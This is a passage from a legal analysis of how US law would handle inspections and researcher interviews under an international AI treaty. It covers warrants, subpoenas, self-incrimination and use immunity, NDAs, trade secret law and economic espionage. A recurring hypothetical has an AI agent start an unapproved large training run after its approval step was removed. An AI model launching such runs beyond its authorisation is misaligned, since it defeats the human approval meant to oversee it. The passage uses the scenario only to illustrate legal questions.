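Necessity would be harder to show. Los Angeles argued in *Patel* that a hotel with time to object could falsify its records. The Court rejected this because officers can get a warrant *ex parte* (without the owner present) and arrive unannounced. They can also guard records they reasonably suspect someone will alter while a judge hears an objection. The city's argument would be even weaker under a treaty that gives notice. The 24 hours' notice in the MIRI draft, for example, would usually be enough time to find a judge.

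Whether inspections would be regular enough depends on their type. The Court has approved inspections of mines at least four times a year, and routine visits to declared labs could follow a similar timetable. Challenge inspections could not, because their timing and targets depend on another state's suspicions. Even if the government successfully claimed the exception, it would save some paperwork on routine visits but get little help with the inspections that owners are most likely to resist.

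### Administrative warrants for labs

The better plan is to rely on administrative warrants from the start. These warrants do not require heavy regulation, although it helped the Justice Department defend them for chemical plants. In *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the Court did not regard the business, an electrical and plumbing contractor, as closely regulated. It still suggested that inspectors could justify a warrant with a general plan based on neutral facts, such as the number of employees in each industry and how often each kind of business needs a visit.

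For AI, the most obvious neutral basis for choosing which labs to inspect is declared computing power. A statute could require every lab above a threshold to declare its chips, then have inspectors visit each lab every year on a random date. There are few frontier labs, so the treaty body could visit all of them and avoid most disputes about selection.

Selecting labs for inspection by computing power alone would miss those with many researchers and few chips, which matters if the treaty restricts research as well as training. The number of research staff could therefore be a second criterion, with larger teams more likely to receive extra visits. The statute should count contractors, or a lab could shrink its declared team by moving people to an outside firm. Staff numbers will become less informative as AI agents do more of the research.

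Both figures come from the lab's own declaration, so a judge would not need to weigh disputed intelligence. But the selection would stop being neutral if a rival state could add a lab to the routine list on suspicion.

Sometimes inspectors may not need to enter. Under *Patel*, an agency can issue an administrative subpoena for records without probable cause, as long as the recipient can object to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. In 2002, the Justice Department counted about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas. By subpoenaing the run logs, the government could learn, before anyone spoke to Engineer A, whether an AI agent had started a training run (Q2).

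### An undeclared lab and thin evidence

Suppose China alleges that fifteen people in an Oakland office are doing banned research on rented chips, and its only evidence is an unnamed source. If Congress copied the chemical rules, the government would need a criminal warrant to enter without consent.

A weak tip can become probable cause if investigators confirm enough of it. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of drug dealing. They confirmed that the couple were travelling much as the writer had predicted, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough for a warrant. The FBI could check the Oakland tip against a cloud provider's billing records and interview former employees. If the records looked ordinary and no former employee would talk, there would be no search.

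Congress could make such cases easier by making it a crime to operate above the declaration threshold without declaring. The government would then need evidence of undeclared chips, which is easier to get than evidence of what researchers are doing with them.

Another option is to apply neutral standards to undeclared buildings. *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) allowed warrants for housing inspections based on the condition of a whole area, without specific information about each home. By analogy, a statute might authorise inspections of every building that draws more than a set amount of electricity. This could expose a hidden data centre, but not the fifteen people in Oakland, who would use no more power than an ordinary office.

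### Researchers who work from home

The law protects homes more strongly than business premises, as the Justice Department acknowledged in 1996. The *Burger* exception concerns commercial property, so it would not extend to an engineer's home. An employer also cannot consent to a search there.

*Camara* allowed administrative warrants for homes, partly because housing inspections were not personal and did not look for evidence of crime. A search of Engineer A's study for research notes would be personal, and if violating the treaty's bans were a crime, the search might well produce evidence of one. Inspectors would probably need A's consent or a criminal warrant. A company run from its founder's apartment would probably get much of the same protection, which is a problem because small teams are the ones a treaty is most likely to miss.

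The problem is less serious for employees of large labs, because a training run that A started from home would still run on the lab's computers or on rented ones and leave records there. Inspectors would mainly miss work that A did on a personal machine.

### Personal devices and chat accounts

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even after arresting its owner. They may hold the phone while they apply for a warrant, to stop the owner from destroying evidence. An FBI agent accompanying the inspectors might be able to hold A's phone in the same way if there were good reason to think it contained evidence of a crime. An administrative warrant for the lab would not normally justify holding the phone.

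Access to chat messages depends largely on who runs the account. The lab can usually hand over messages from its own workplace system. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant issued under criminal procedure before it can make a provider disclose the contents of recent messages in A's personal account. If the service uses end-to-end encryption, the provider may have no readable copy, leaving the phones at either end as the only source.

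Congress could reduce the problem by requiring labs to keep project discussions on company systems. Financial regulators already enforce a similar rule, and have fined banks whose staff discussed business on WhatsApp without keeping records. A determined violator would ignore the requirement, but project messages on a personal account would then be a violation in themselves.

### Why a warrant does not produce answers

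As at a chemical plant, a warrant would let officials search a lab without obliging anyone inside to explain what they found.

The workplace safety statute at issue in *Barlow's* treats entry and testimony separately. It lets inspectors question employees in private during an inspection, so an employer cannot insist on sitting in. If an employee refuses to talk, the government has to subpoena their testimony, which is a separate power under the statute.

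## Making a researcher answer: subpoenas, self-incrimination and immunity

An American agency can subpoena testimony only if Congress has given it that power, as Congress did for workplace safety inspectors. Stockton warned in 1992 that a chemical weapons authority without subpoena power could learn only what people agreed to tell it. The same would be true of an agency that interviewed AI researchers under a treaty.

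A subpoenaed researcher might still refuse to answer, because the Fifth Amendment lets people withhold testimony that could help convict them of a crime. The government can compel the testimony by promising not to use it against the researcher, but it may then be unable to prosecute them.

### How an administrative subpoena works

An agency can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's approval. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court required only that the investigation have a lawful purpose, that the material be relevant, and that the demand be specific and not excessive. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), it added that an agency may investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law. Routine treaty inspections have the same purpose, so a treaty interview should easily meet this standard.

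Subpoenas are slow to enforce, though. If a witness ignores one, the agency usually has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the witness can be punished for contempt only after disobeying that order. Congress can also make the refusal itself a crime, as Stockton notes it did for securities investigations. A court fight could take weeks or months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention limits a challenge inspection to 84 hours. Compelled interviews would therefore often happen after the inspectors had left.

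Existing powers to compel testimony would not work for treaty interviews. A federal grand jury can summon witnesses, but it investigates crimes, and its secrecy rules would generally keep the transcript from treaty inspectors. Federal courts can order testimony for a "foreign or international tribunal", but in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022) the Supreme Court limited this to governmental bodies that decide disputes, which would exclude an inspection team that only gathers facts.

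### What Stockton proposed and what Congress enacted

The draft chemical treaty of 1991 gave inspectors a right to interview anyone who worked at a facility. The inspected state could object that a question was irrelevant, and the inspectors could record the objection in their report. Stockton thought that an employee's refusal to answer would presumably put the United States in breach of the treaty, and recommended three measures:

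- **Subpoenas.** The authority running inspections would get the power that the Toxic Substances Control Act gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which can order people to testify, produce documents and answer questions. The subpoenas would not reach classified information.
- **Use immunity.** If a witness claimed the Fifth Amendment, the authority would ask the Attorney General to guarantee that prosecutors would not use the forced testimony. The guarantee would cover all offences, including those unrelated to chemical weapons.
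- **Exclusion of inspection evidence.** The United States would be able to give up using anything that inspectors found in later prosecutions. A narrower version would still allow prosecutions for making or trading chemical weapons.

The exclusion was prudent rather than legally necessary, since courts already let prosecutors use evidence from regulatory inspections. Stockton expected judges to tolerate more intrusive inspections if the findings could not send anyone to prison. The study's simplest suggestion was to drop the treaty's requirement that states pass criminal laws.

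Congress adopted none of the three. The Clinton administration's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), came closest. It would have allowed the lead agency to subpoena testimony and "answers to questions", and a court could have punished continued refusal as contempt. It had no immunity clause, so witnesses could still have claimed the Fifth Amendment if their answers might incriminate them.

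The Senate Judiciary Committee then replaced the whole text with a version that had no subpoena power. In the statements recorded on 23 May 1997, when the replacement passed, senators discussed warrants, trade secrets and the president's right to refuse inspections, but none explained why the subpoena power had been removed (Congressional Record, *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*, 1997). According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the bill became law unamended as part of a large spending act in 1998, so no House–Senate conference reopened the question.

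| Stockton's proposal, 1992 | Administration's bill, April 1997 | 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power to subpoena testimony | Included | Absent |
| Use immunity for forced testimony | Absent | Absent |
| No prosecutions based on inspection evidence | Absent | Absent |
| No criminal penalties, or only for breaking the treaty's main bans | Up to two years in prison for obstructing an inspection, besides penalties for chemical weapons | The same, but up to one year for obstruction |

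The U.S. Code requires officials to share inspection information with other federal agencies to enforce the Act "or any other law", which is nearly the opposite of how Stockton wanted evidence handled.

Another clause lets federal courts compel any action that the Act or the Convention requires. The government probably could not use it in place of a subpoena to make an employee talk, because neither the Act nor the Convention requires individual employees to answer. The Convention's duty to give inspectors information falls on the United States.

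### Who accompanies the inspectors

The 1998 Act also determines which American officials may hear what employees say. Under the U.S. Code, an FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, except at plants where the United States destroys its own chemical weapons. Staff of the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not accompany the teams.

Congress seems to have wanted the FBI there mainly to watch the inspectors. In 1999 it arranged to reimburse the bureau up to $2 million over two years for this work, under the heading "Protection of United States Companies". Keeping regulators out also protects companies, because EPA staff won't be there to notice an unrelated problem such as a leaking drum. But this protection is limited, since the host team may have to report the leak to the EPA afterwards.

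The arrangement is much worse for employees than for their employer because it excludes officials who might fine the employer but includes one who investigates crimes and could arrest the employee being questioned.

If the inspectors under an AI treaty were Chinese officials, the United States would still want counterintelligence officers nearby. Congress could keep the FBI agent out of the interview room, or it could allow in an agent whom the statute bars from passing answers to prosecutors. The second option seems better, because the agent could still object if an inspector asked about chip designs or military customers.

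### Who can refuse to answer

Under the Fifth Amendment, no person "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". People can claim this privilege in a civil or administrative interview if prosecutors might later use the answers. It protects noncitizens in the United States as well as citizens, so Engineer A's Chinese nationality makes no difference.

Companies do not have the privilege. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the president of two small companies had to hand over their records even if the contents incriminated him personally. A lab would likewise have to produce its run logs, as would a three-person start-up if incorporated. A statute could also require a named employee to approve every large training run in writing. The lab's records would then usually show who ordered the run (Q4), without anyone having to question A.

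The privilege covers confessions and, under *Hoffman v. United States* (1951), answers that would provide a link in the chain of evidence needed for a prosecution. A judge should reject a claim of privilege only if the answer clearly could not do this. Innocent people can claim the privilege too. In *Ohio v. Reiner* (2001), a babysitter who denied harming a baby could still refuse to testify, because prosecutors might have used her account of being with the child to build a case against her.

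But the privilege applies only when the danger is criminal punishment. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the Court held that the privilege did not stop the government from using a company owner's compulsory report of an oil spill to impose a civil penalty. The risk of losing a job or a visa is not enough either. Nor is the risk of deportation, which courts treat as a civil matter, even though Engineer A might fear it more than a fine.

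Witnesses also have to claim the privilege. In *Minnesota v. Murphy* (1984), a man who was required to be truthful with his probation officer admitted to a rape and murder. Prosecutors could use the confession because he had answered instead of claiming the privilege. An engineer who answers a treaty inspector out of politeness, or because the lab has told everyone to be helpful, risks having those answers used in a prosecution.

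A witness who answers some questions can lose the right to refuse related ones. Jane Rogers told a grand jury that she had been treasurer of the Communist Party in Denver and had given its records to someone else, but she refused to name that person. In *Rogers v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court held that she could not withhold the details because she had already revealed the incriminating facts. An engineer who admits in answer to Q2 that an AI agent started a run without approval may find it hard to refuse Q4, so a careful lawyer would probably advise A to claim the privilege before answering either question.

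### How use immunity removes the privilege

The leading case is *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). A grand jury was investigating whether a dentist had performed unnecessary work on young men to help them avoid the draft. Charles Kastigar and another witness refused to answer questions despite being granted use immunity. They argued they were entitled to transactional immunity, which would have prevented any prosecution for the events they described.

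The Court ruled against them. The privilege protects people from having to supply evidence against themselves, and use immunity provides the same protection if it covers both the testimony and any evidence investigators derive from it. The government may still prosecute the witness, but it must prove that all its evidence came from sources "wholly independent" of the testimony. A witness with this immunity has no Fifth Amendment reason to stay silent and can go to jail for refusing to answer.

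Federal law already has a procedure for granting use immunity, but it would not work under the 1998 Act. With the Attorney General's approval, an agency can order a witness to testify in a "proceeding" before it, which the immunity statute defines as one where the agency can issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony. So by dropping the subpoenas, Congress also ruled out immunity orders in chemical inspections. Stockton had also noticed that an interview by international inspectors might not count as a proceeding before an American agency. The study proposed amending the definition to include such interviews, and an AI statute would need a similar amendment.

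Congress could instead grant immunity automatically to anyone who gave a treaty interview. This would be faster, but automatic immunity has previously shielded people the government wanted to prosecute. In the early 1900s, executives of the large meatpacking companies gave information to a federal commissioner who was investigating the companies. When the government later prosecuted the executives, a judge dismissed the charges in 1906 because an old immunity law covered their cooperation. Newspapers called this an "immunity bath", and Congress narrowed the law that year. Under automatic immunity, an executive who had approved a banned training run could volunteer for an interview to avoid prosecution. Immunity should therefore depend on a subpoena, a refusal to answer, and a decision that the information justifies granting it.

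### The choice between answers and convictions

A treaty that makes banned research a crime gives researchers a reason not to discuss it. Stockton saw the same conflict in the chemical treaty, which was meant to deter governments through extensive disclosure but also put the people making the disclosures at risk of prosecution. The MIRI draft has the same problem because it requires each state to penalise banned research.

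Use immunity makes it harder to prosecute a witness later because prosecutors must prove that their evidence does not derive from the immunized testimony. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under use immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran and aid to Nicaraguan rebels. The hearings were broadcast on national television. Prosecutors had sealed much of their evidence beforehand and avoided the broadcasts. A jury convicted North in 1989, but a federal appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990 because hearing his testimony might have influenced what witnesses said at his trial. The government dropped the case the following year.

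Fewer people would learn what was said in a treaty interview than heard North's testimony, but the interview could still taint witnesses in the same way. Inspectors would write a report, officials in two governments would read it, and they might question A's colleagues about what A had said. Any testimony those colleagues later gave against A would be open to challenge. The government could reduce this risk by sealing its existing evidence before the interview and keeping prosecutors away from the transcript. But to keep a prosecution possible, officials would have to restrict the information sharing that the treaty was meant to produce.

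One way to ease the conflict is for Congress to punish violations only with civil penalties, so that answers to Q2 and Q4 would no longer be incriminating because of those violations. But without a crime, the government could not get a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. Civil fines might also do little to deter a lab that expects to earn billions from a banned method.

A better compromise would make only the people who order or approve a banned run criminally liable. The statute would also have to exempt other staff from charges of conspiracy or aiding the offence, or many of them could still be prosecuted. Most engineers could then answer without needing immunity, and inspectors could use their answers to investigate more senior people. The senior people would keep the privilege, but by then the government might have enough evidence to prosecute them without their testimony.

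Stockton's proposal to exclude other inspection evidence fits AI less well. The Constitution requires the government to protect forced testimony, but it doesn't require the same protection for a company's logs. Logs would often be the best evidence of a banned run, and excluding them would make even the clearest violations hard to prosecute. Granting use immunity for testimony, without excluding other evidence, seems better.

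### The risk of prosecution in another country

Engineer A might worry less about American prosecutors than about Chinese ones, since Chinese law can punish people for disclosing certain information. The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination does not cover that risk. Aloyzas Balsys, a Lithuanian immigrant, refused to tell the Justice Department what he had done during the Second World War because he feared prosecution by Lithuania, Israel or Germany. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the privilege applies only to prosecutions by American governments, state or federal.

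But the Court said that Balsys might have had a stronger argument if the United States and its allies had passed similar criminal laws against an international offence, and the United States had been granting immunity to collect evidence for foreign prosecutors. An AI treaty could come close to meeting both conditions if it required the United States and China to ban the same research and share interview transcripts. A's lawyer could then argue that the two governments were working together, so American immunity was not enough.

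The treaty could weaken this argument by barring both states from using interview answers in a criminal case against the person who gave them. American courts could not enforce that in China, but the ban would show that the United States was not collecting evidence for Chinese prosecutors.

*United States v. Allen* (2017) concerned testimony compelled abroad and its effect on an American prosecution. British regulators had forced two traders in London, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to answer questions about rigging an interest rate. The traders could have been jailed for refusing. The regulators then showed the transcripts to a former colleague, who later became an important witness for American prosecutors. A jury in New York convicted both traders, but the federal appeals court there threw out the case.

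The court held that American prosecutors cannot use testimony that a foreign government has compelled, even if the questioning was lawful in that country. Prosecutors must also prove that the testimony did not influence their witnesses, which the prosecutors in this case had failed to do. If China forced Engineer B to answer questions in Beijing, prosecutors could not use those answers in a case against B in New York. Courts in California do not have to follow the ruling, but they would probably find it persuasive.

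*Allen* makes it important for states to agree on who questions a researcher first. A foreign inspector with the power to compel answers could unintentionally damage an American prosecution. The American government would want advance notice of such an interview so it could seal its own evidence.

### When the employer demands an answer

A lab might tell its staff to answer the inspectors or lose their jobs. Whether this counts as compulsion under the Fifth Amendment depends mainly on why the lab does it.

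Prosecutors cannot use answers against an employee if a public employer got them by threatening to fire the employee for staying silent. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), investigators told police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets that they could refuse to answer but would lose their jobs if they refused. The officers answered, and prosecutors used their answers to convict them. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions because it found that the threat of dismissal had coerced the answers.

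The Constitution generally does not restrict private employers, so a lab that decides on its own to fire engineers for refusing to answer does not violate A's Fifth Amendment rights. Prosecutors could use whatever A said to keep the job. This changes if the government is behind the threat of firing, and two New York cases show how a court might decide that it is.

The first, *United States v. Stein*, involved the accounting firm KPMG, which prosecutors were investigating over illegal tax shelters. Under Justice Department policy at the time, prosecutors could view a company's payment of its employees' legal fees as a sign that it was not cooperating. KPMG capped the fees and stopped paying for employees who refused to talk to prosecutors. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the government had caused this pressure, and he suppressed statements by two of the defendants. An appeals court upheld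 his dismissal of charges against thirteen defendants in 2008, but it relied on their right to a lawyer and did not decide the Fifth Amendment question.

In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), Deutsche Bank's lawyers had repeatedly interviewed a trader, Gavin Black, who would have lost his job if he refused. Another federal judge found that the government had effectively outsourced its investigation to the bank, directing the lawyers' work and receiving regular reports. She therefore treated Black's statements as compelled under *Garrity*, but let his conviction stand because she found that prosecutors had not used the statements against him. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 2022 because the evidence did not prove fraud.

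Together, the cases suggest that prosecutors cannot use an employee's answers when officials direct the questioning or cause the employer's threat. General encouragement to cooperate is probably not enough to bar the answers. A treaty statute that required labs to dismiss employees who refused to answer almost certainly would bar them. Fining labs for each refusal would be nearly as risky, since it would give them an obvious reason to pressure employees to answer.

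If the statute required labs to make their staff answer, *Garrity* would probably protect the answers from prosecutors, and inspectors would get information without seeking an immunity order. Some drafters might see this as an advantage, but nobody would know the exact scope of the immunity until a court ruled on it years later. A written order is clearer for the engineer and lets prosecutors prepare. It also leaves the employer out of the decision, which matters if the person demanding cooperation also ordered the run.

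### False answers, lawyers and compelled speech

Immunity does not protect a witness who lies. Under federal law, a person who knowingly makes a false statement about something important in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years, even if the person was not under oath. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), a union official falsely answered "no" when federal agents at his home asked whether he had taken money from an employer. The Supreme Court held that even a simple denial counts as a false statement. If A answers "no" to Q2, knowing that the answer is false, and the logs show that an AI agent started the run, A could face charges.

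The rule less clearly covers a lie to a foreign inspector when no American official is asking the questions. If a US agency organised the interview under the implementing legislation, a court would probably find that the matter was within the agency's jurisdiction. Congress could remove the doubt by making it a crime to lie knowingly in a treaty interview. The statute should make clear that honest mistakes are not crimes, because engineers often have to recall which of several hundred runs used which settings.

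Engineers should also be able to bring a lawyer. The constitutional right to a lawyer in criminal cases generally starts only after charges, but the Administrative Procedure Act lets anyone whom an agency compels to appear bring one, though it does not require the government to pay. The lab may offer its own lawyer, but that lawyer represents the company and may have to tell its management what A says, so A needs a different lawyer if A's manager ordered the run. Public funding for independent lawyers would cost little because the top AI companies have few technical staff.

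The First Amendment is also unlikely to excuse researchers from answering factual questions, though some might argue that its protection of speech includes a right not to speak. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to exempt even journalists protecting their sources from the ordinary duty to testify before a grand jury.

The objection is stronger if inspectors ask for opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court covering California blocked part of a state law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the requirement forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A question such as "Do you think this model is dangerous?" would be easier to challenge than Q2 or Q4, and the answer would be harder to check.

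### Engineer A's answers to Q2 and Q4

Suppose Congress has made unapproved large training runs a crime for everyone involved, and an AI agent starts one. Researcher A wrote the script that let the agent do this, after a manager told A to remove the approval step.

If the AI statute copied the 1998 Act, A could decline both questions. If A answered truthfully, prosecutors could use everything A said.

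If Congress added subpoenas but no immunity, A would have to appear and claim the privilege. A judge would very likely uphold the claim for Q2, because "yes" would be evidence that the crime took place and that A knew about it. For Q4, A could not refuse merely to protect the manager, because the privilege does not cover other people's crimes. But A should still be able to claim it under *Hoffman*, because naming the manager would show that A received the instruction and could lead investigators to the messages in which A agreed to carry it out.

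An immunity order would require A to answer both questions. The manager would have no immunity, and A could become the main witness at the manager's trial. Prosecutors could still charge A if they had obtained the script and the messages before the interview, which is a good reason to subpoena the lab's records first.

A would still have reasons to hesitate. The immunity statute limits the use of A's answers only in criminal cases, so immigration officials might use them to cancel A's visa, and A could then end up in China, where American immunity would not apply. Congress could forbid the use of interview answers in immigration cases, which would probably do more to make A talk than adding a year to the possible prison term for refusing. The lab might also sue A for revealing its secrets, since immunity from prosecution does not release an employee from a contract.

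## Trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements

A lab that sues an engineer for revealing its secrets can rely on an NDA, trade secret law, or both. An NDA can cover almost anything the lab calls confidential. Trade secret law covers less, but it applies even if the engineer signed nothing. The name of an unreleased project would usually fall under the NDA alone, while a new training method would probably fall under both.

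### What researchers sign

AI companies normally have new staff sign a confidentiality agreement, and the duty to keep trade secrets confidential usually has no end date. Labs in California rely heavily on these agreements because the state does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

The best-known dispute concerned OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested shares, which they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested shares and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise the company. They still had a duty of confidentiality, which is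 the obligation that matters in a treaty interview.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements also required staff to get permission before giving information to federal regulators. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding people who want to report to the agency. No similar rule protects people who talk to treaty inspectors.

Companies rarely publish their contracts, so it is hard to check what researchers sign now. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*, a newsletter from mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute had compared the whistleblowing systems of leading AI companies and was urging all of them to publish their policies. The newsletter also gives an idea of the money at stake, citing projections that OpenAI's stock-based pay reached $4.4 billion in 2024, more than the company's revenue. Even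 if a lab leaves vested shares alone, an engineer it fires loses the unvested ones.

Companies also sue, as xAI did in August 2025, alleging that a former engineer, Xuechen Li, had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can also award damages for the owner's losses and the defendant's gains, and can add up to twice that amount if the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously. An engineer who earned nothing and spoke only to inspectors would probably owe little, but defending the lawsuit could still be ruinous.

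A subpoena from an American agency removes most of this risk. NDAs commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, and courts are reluctant to let a private contract obstruct a government investigation. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court stopped a company from enforcing settlement agreements that barred employees from talking to the EEOC, which was investigating sexual harassment at the company. So NDAs are mainly a problem for voluntary interviews, and for interviews by foreign officials who cannot legally compel answers in the United States.

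### Whom the law lets researchers tell

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to some people who reveal trade secrets, in a provision at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). Outside court filings, a disclosure must meet three conditions:

- The person makes it in confidence.
- It goes, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local government official or to a lawyer.
- Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

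An inspector from China or from an international body, even one that the United States helped to create, does not meet the second condition. The same chapter of the U.S. Code defines foreign governments' agents and instrumentalities separately, so a court is unlikely to read "government official" as including them.

Having an American official in the room might not help. A's lawyer could argue that A was telling the official and the inspector merely overheard, but a judge could easily treat this as two disclosures and protect only the one to the official. The third condition is also a problem in a routine inspection because nobody suspects a violation yet. The immunity covers only liability under trade secret law, so an employer could still sue for breach of contract, although a judge might refuse to enforce the contract on public policy grounds.

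It is safer for A to tell only the American official, who then passes the answer to the inspectors. This protects A if there is a suspected violation, but it moves the legal risk to the official. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal business secrets without legal authority, so the treaty's implementing legislation would have to provide that authority.

Whistleblower laws written for AI have the same gap. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Engineer A, who trains models, might not qualify. Even if Engineer A did, the law would not protect disclosures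 to a treaty body, because a treaty body is not a federal authority.

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, it would protect people who report "AI violations", such as security vulnerabilities and threats to public safety, inside the company or to the government. An employee who suffered retaliation could get reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. If Congress made unapproved training runs illegal, the act would very likely cover reports of them to an American agency, but it would not cover reports to inspectors from Beijing or an international body.

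The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI is much broader. Article X would protect people who give information to "the coalition or a Party", so an American engineer could report an American lab directly to China.

| Law or proposal | Whom a researcher may tell | What about | Covers a Chinese inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | US federal, state and local officials; lawyers | Suspected violations of law | No |
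| SB 53 (California) | State attorney general, federal authorities, responsible people in the company | Catastrophic dangers; violations of SB 53's own rules | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | US government; people inside the company | "AI violations" | No |
| MIRI draft, Article X | The treaty body or any member state | Treaty violations; serious extinction risks | Yes |

### When an answer could count as economic espionage

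The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes some disclosures a crime. Section 1832 sets a prison term of up to ten years for stealing trade secrets with intent to convert them to someone else's economic benefit. An engineer who answers a treaty body's questions for no reward is unlikely to violate it. Section 1831 sets a term of up to 15 years for taking or passing on trade secrets when the person intends or knows that this will benefit a foreign government, so it is a greater risk if the inspector works for China.

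The most important recent case involved Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who was a software engineer at Google. In spring 2022 he began copying text from internal documents about Google's AI supercomputers into the notes application on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. In 2023 he founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, which planned to train large models. He also applied to a Chinese government talent programme and, according to the Justice Department, wrote that he wanted to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

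A San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

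Timing was a large part of the problem. Ding finished uploading the files in spring 2023, but the evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state bodies came mostly from that autumn. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct, Courthouse News reported. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge said even the autumn evidence suggested only that Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". Nothing at trial showed that he meant to hand the secrets to an official.

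The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is challenging the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

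Ding's partial acquittal would not help an interviewee much. If Engineer A explains a training method to a Chinese inspector, A knows that a Chinese official is receiving it. A could argue that the purpose was to comply with a treaty, but section 1831 also covers people who know that a foreign government will benefit. It also doesn't matter that China never recruited A. Chhabria had ruled earlier in Ding's case that the government need not prove foreign sponsorship of the theft, as Courthouse News reported, and the Second Circuit reached the same conclusion in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024).

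A's protection therefore depends on authorisation. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for federal courts in California, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, covers a person who "communicated" or "conveyed" a secret "without authorization". A's answer is not a crime under this section if the lab has permitted it in writing or a statute permits it. General consent to an inspection gives less certain protection. A lab that let inspectors in and told its staff to cooperate could later argue that it had never agreed to share the details of its best method.

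The Justice Department would probably not prosecute someone for answering an inspector the United States had invited. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, and relations with China could deteriorate in that time, so a careful lawyer would want the authorisation in writing before the interview.

### Why the draft treaty's clause is not enough

Article X of the MIRI draft makes contract terms "void and unenforceable" if they limit "protected disclosures". It also bars civil and criminal actions against the people it protects and requires countries to offer them asylum. Congress could enact the contract provision without much difficulty, since the Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts applies only to U.S. states.

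This protection applies to covered whistleblowers, whom Scher and colleagues define as people who, in good faith, give credible information about actual, attempted or planned violations, or about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. The draft does not define "protected disclosures" separately, so the phrase presumably means disclosures of that kind.

An ordinary interviewee has usually seen no violation. Suppose a researcher says that no AI agent started a training run, and supports this by explaining how the lab approves runs and what each recent run was for. The inspectors need that answer, but it contains confidential information and reports nothing wrong. The employer could therefore sue the researcher for giving it, but could not sue if the researcher had reported an unapproved run.

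The treaty's text gives little support for arguing that answering inspectors is part of reporting under the treaty. The interviews appear in Article IX, which has no clause on contracts. An engineer also can't always tell beforehand whether an answer will reveal a violation, so the protection should cover any truthful answer to an authorised question, whether or not it reveals one.

The draft also gives companies little reason to trust that their secrets will stay with the inspectors. Article IX directs the treaty's technical body to keep as much sensitive information confidential as it can when it compiles interview reports. But Article X requires the body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, without filtering, so China would receive an American lab's secrets however careful the body was under Article IX.

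### How the 1998 Act compensates companies for leaks

Chemical companies had similar fears about treaty inspections in the 1990s, and Congress responded by letting them sue the federal government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, a company that loses proprietary information because of an inspection can claim compensation from the United States for taking its property, even if a foreign inspector leaked the information. The Act treats the inspector's conduct as the government's own, and the government can't claim immunity from the suit.

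The company must first give a year's notice, during which the State Department seeks redress through diplomacy and other means. In court, the company must produce enough evidence to support a finding that inspectors took or divulged its information without authorisation. The government must then disprove the claim. This favours companies, because a leak is very hard to prove and almost as hard to disprove.

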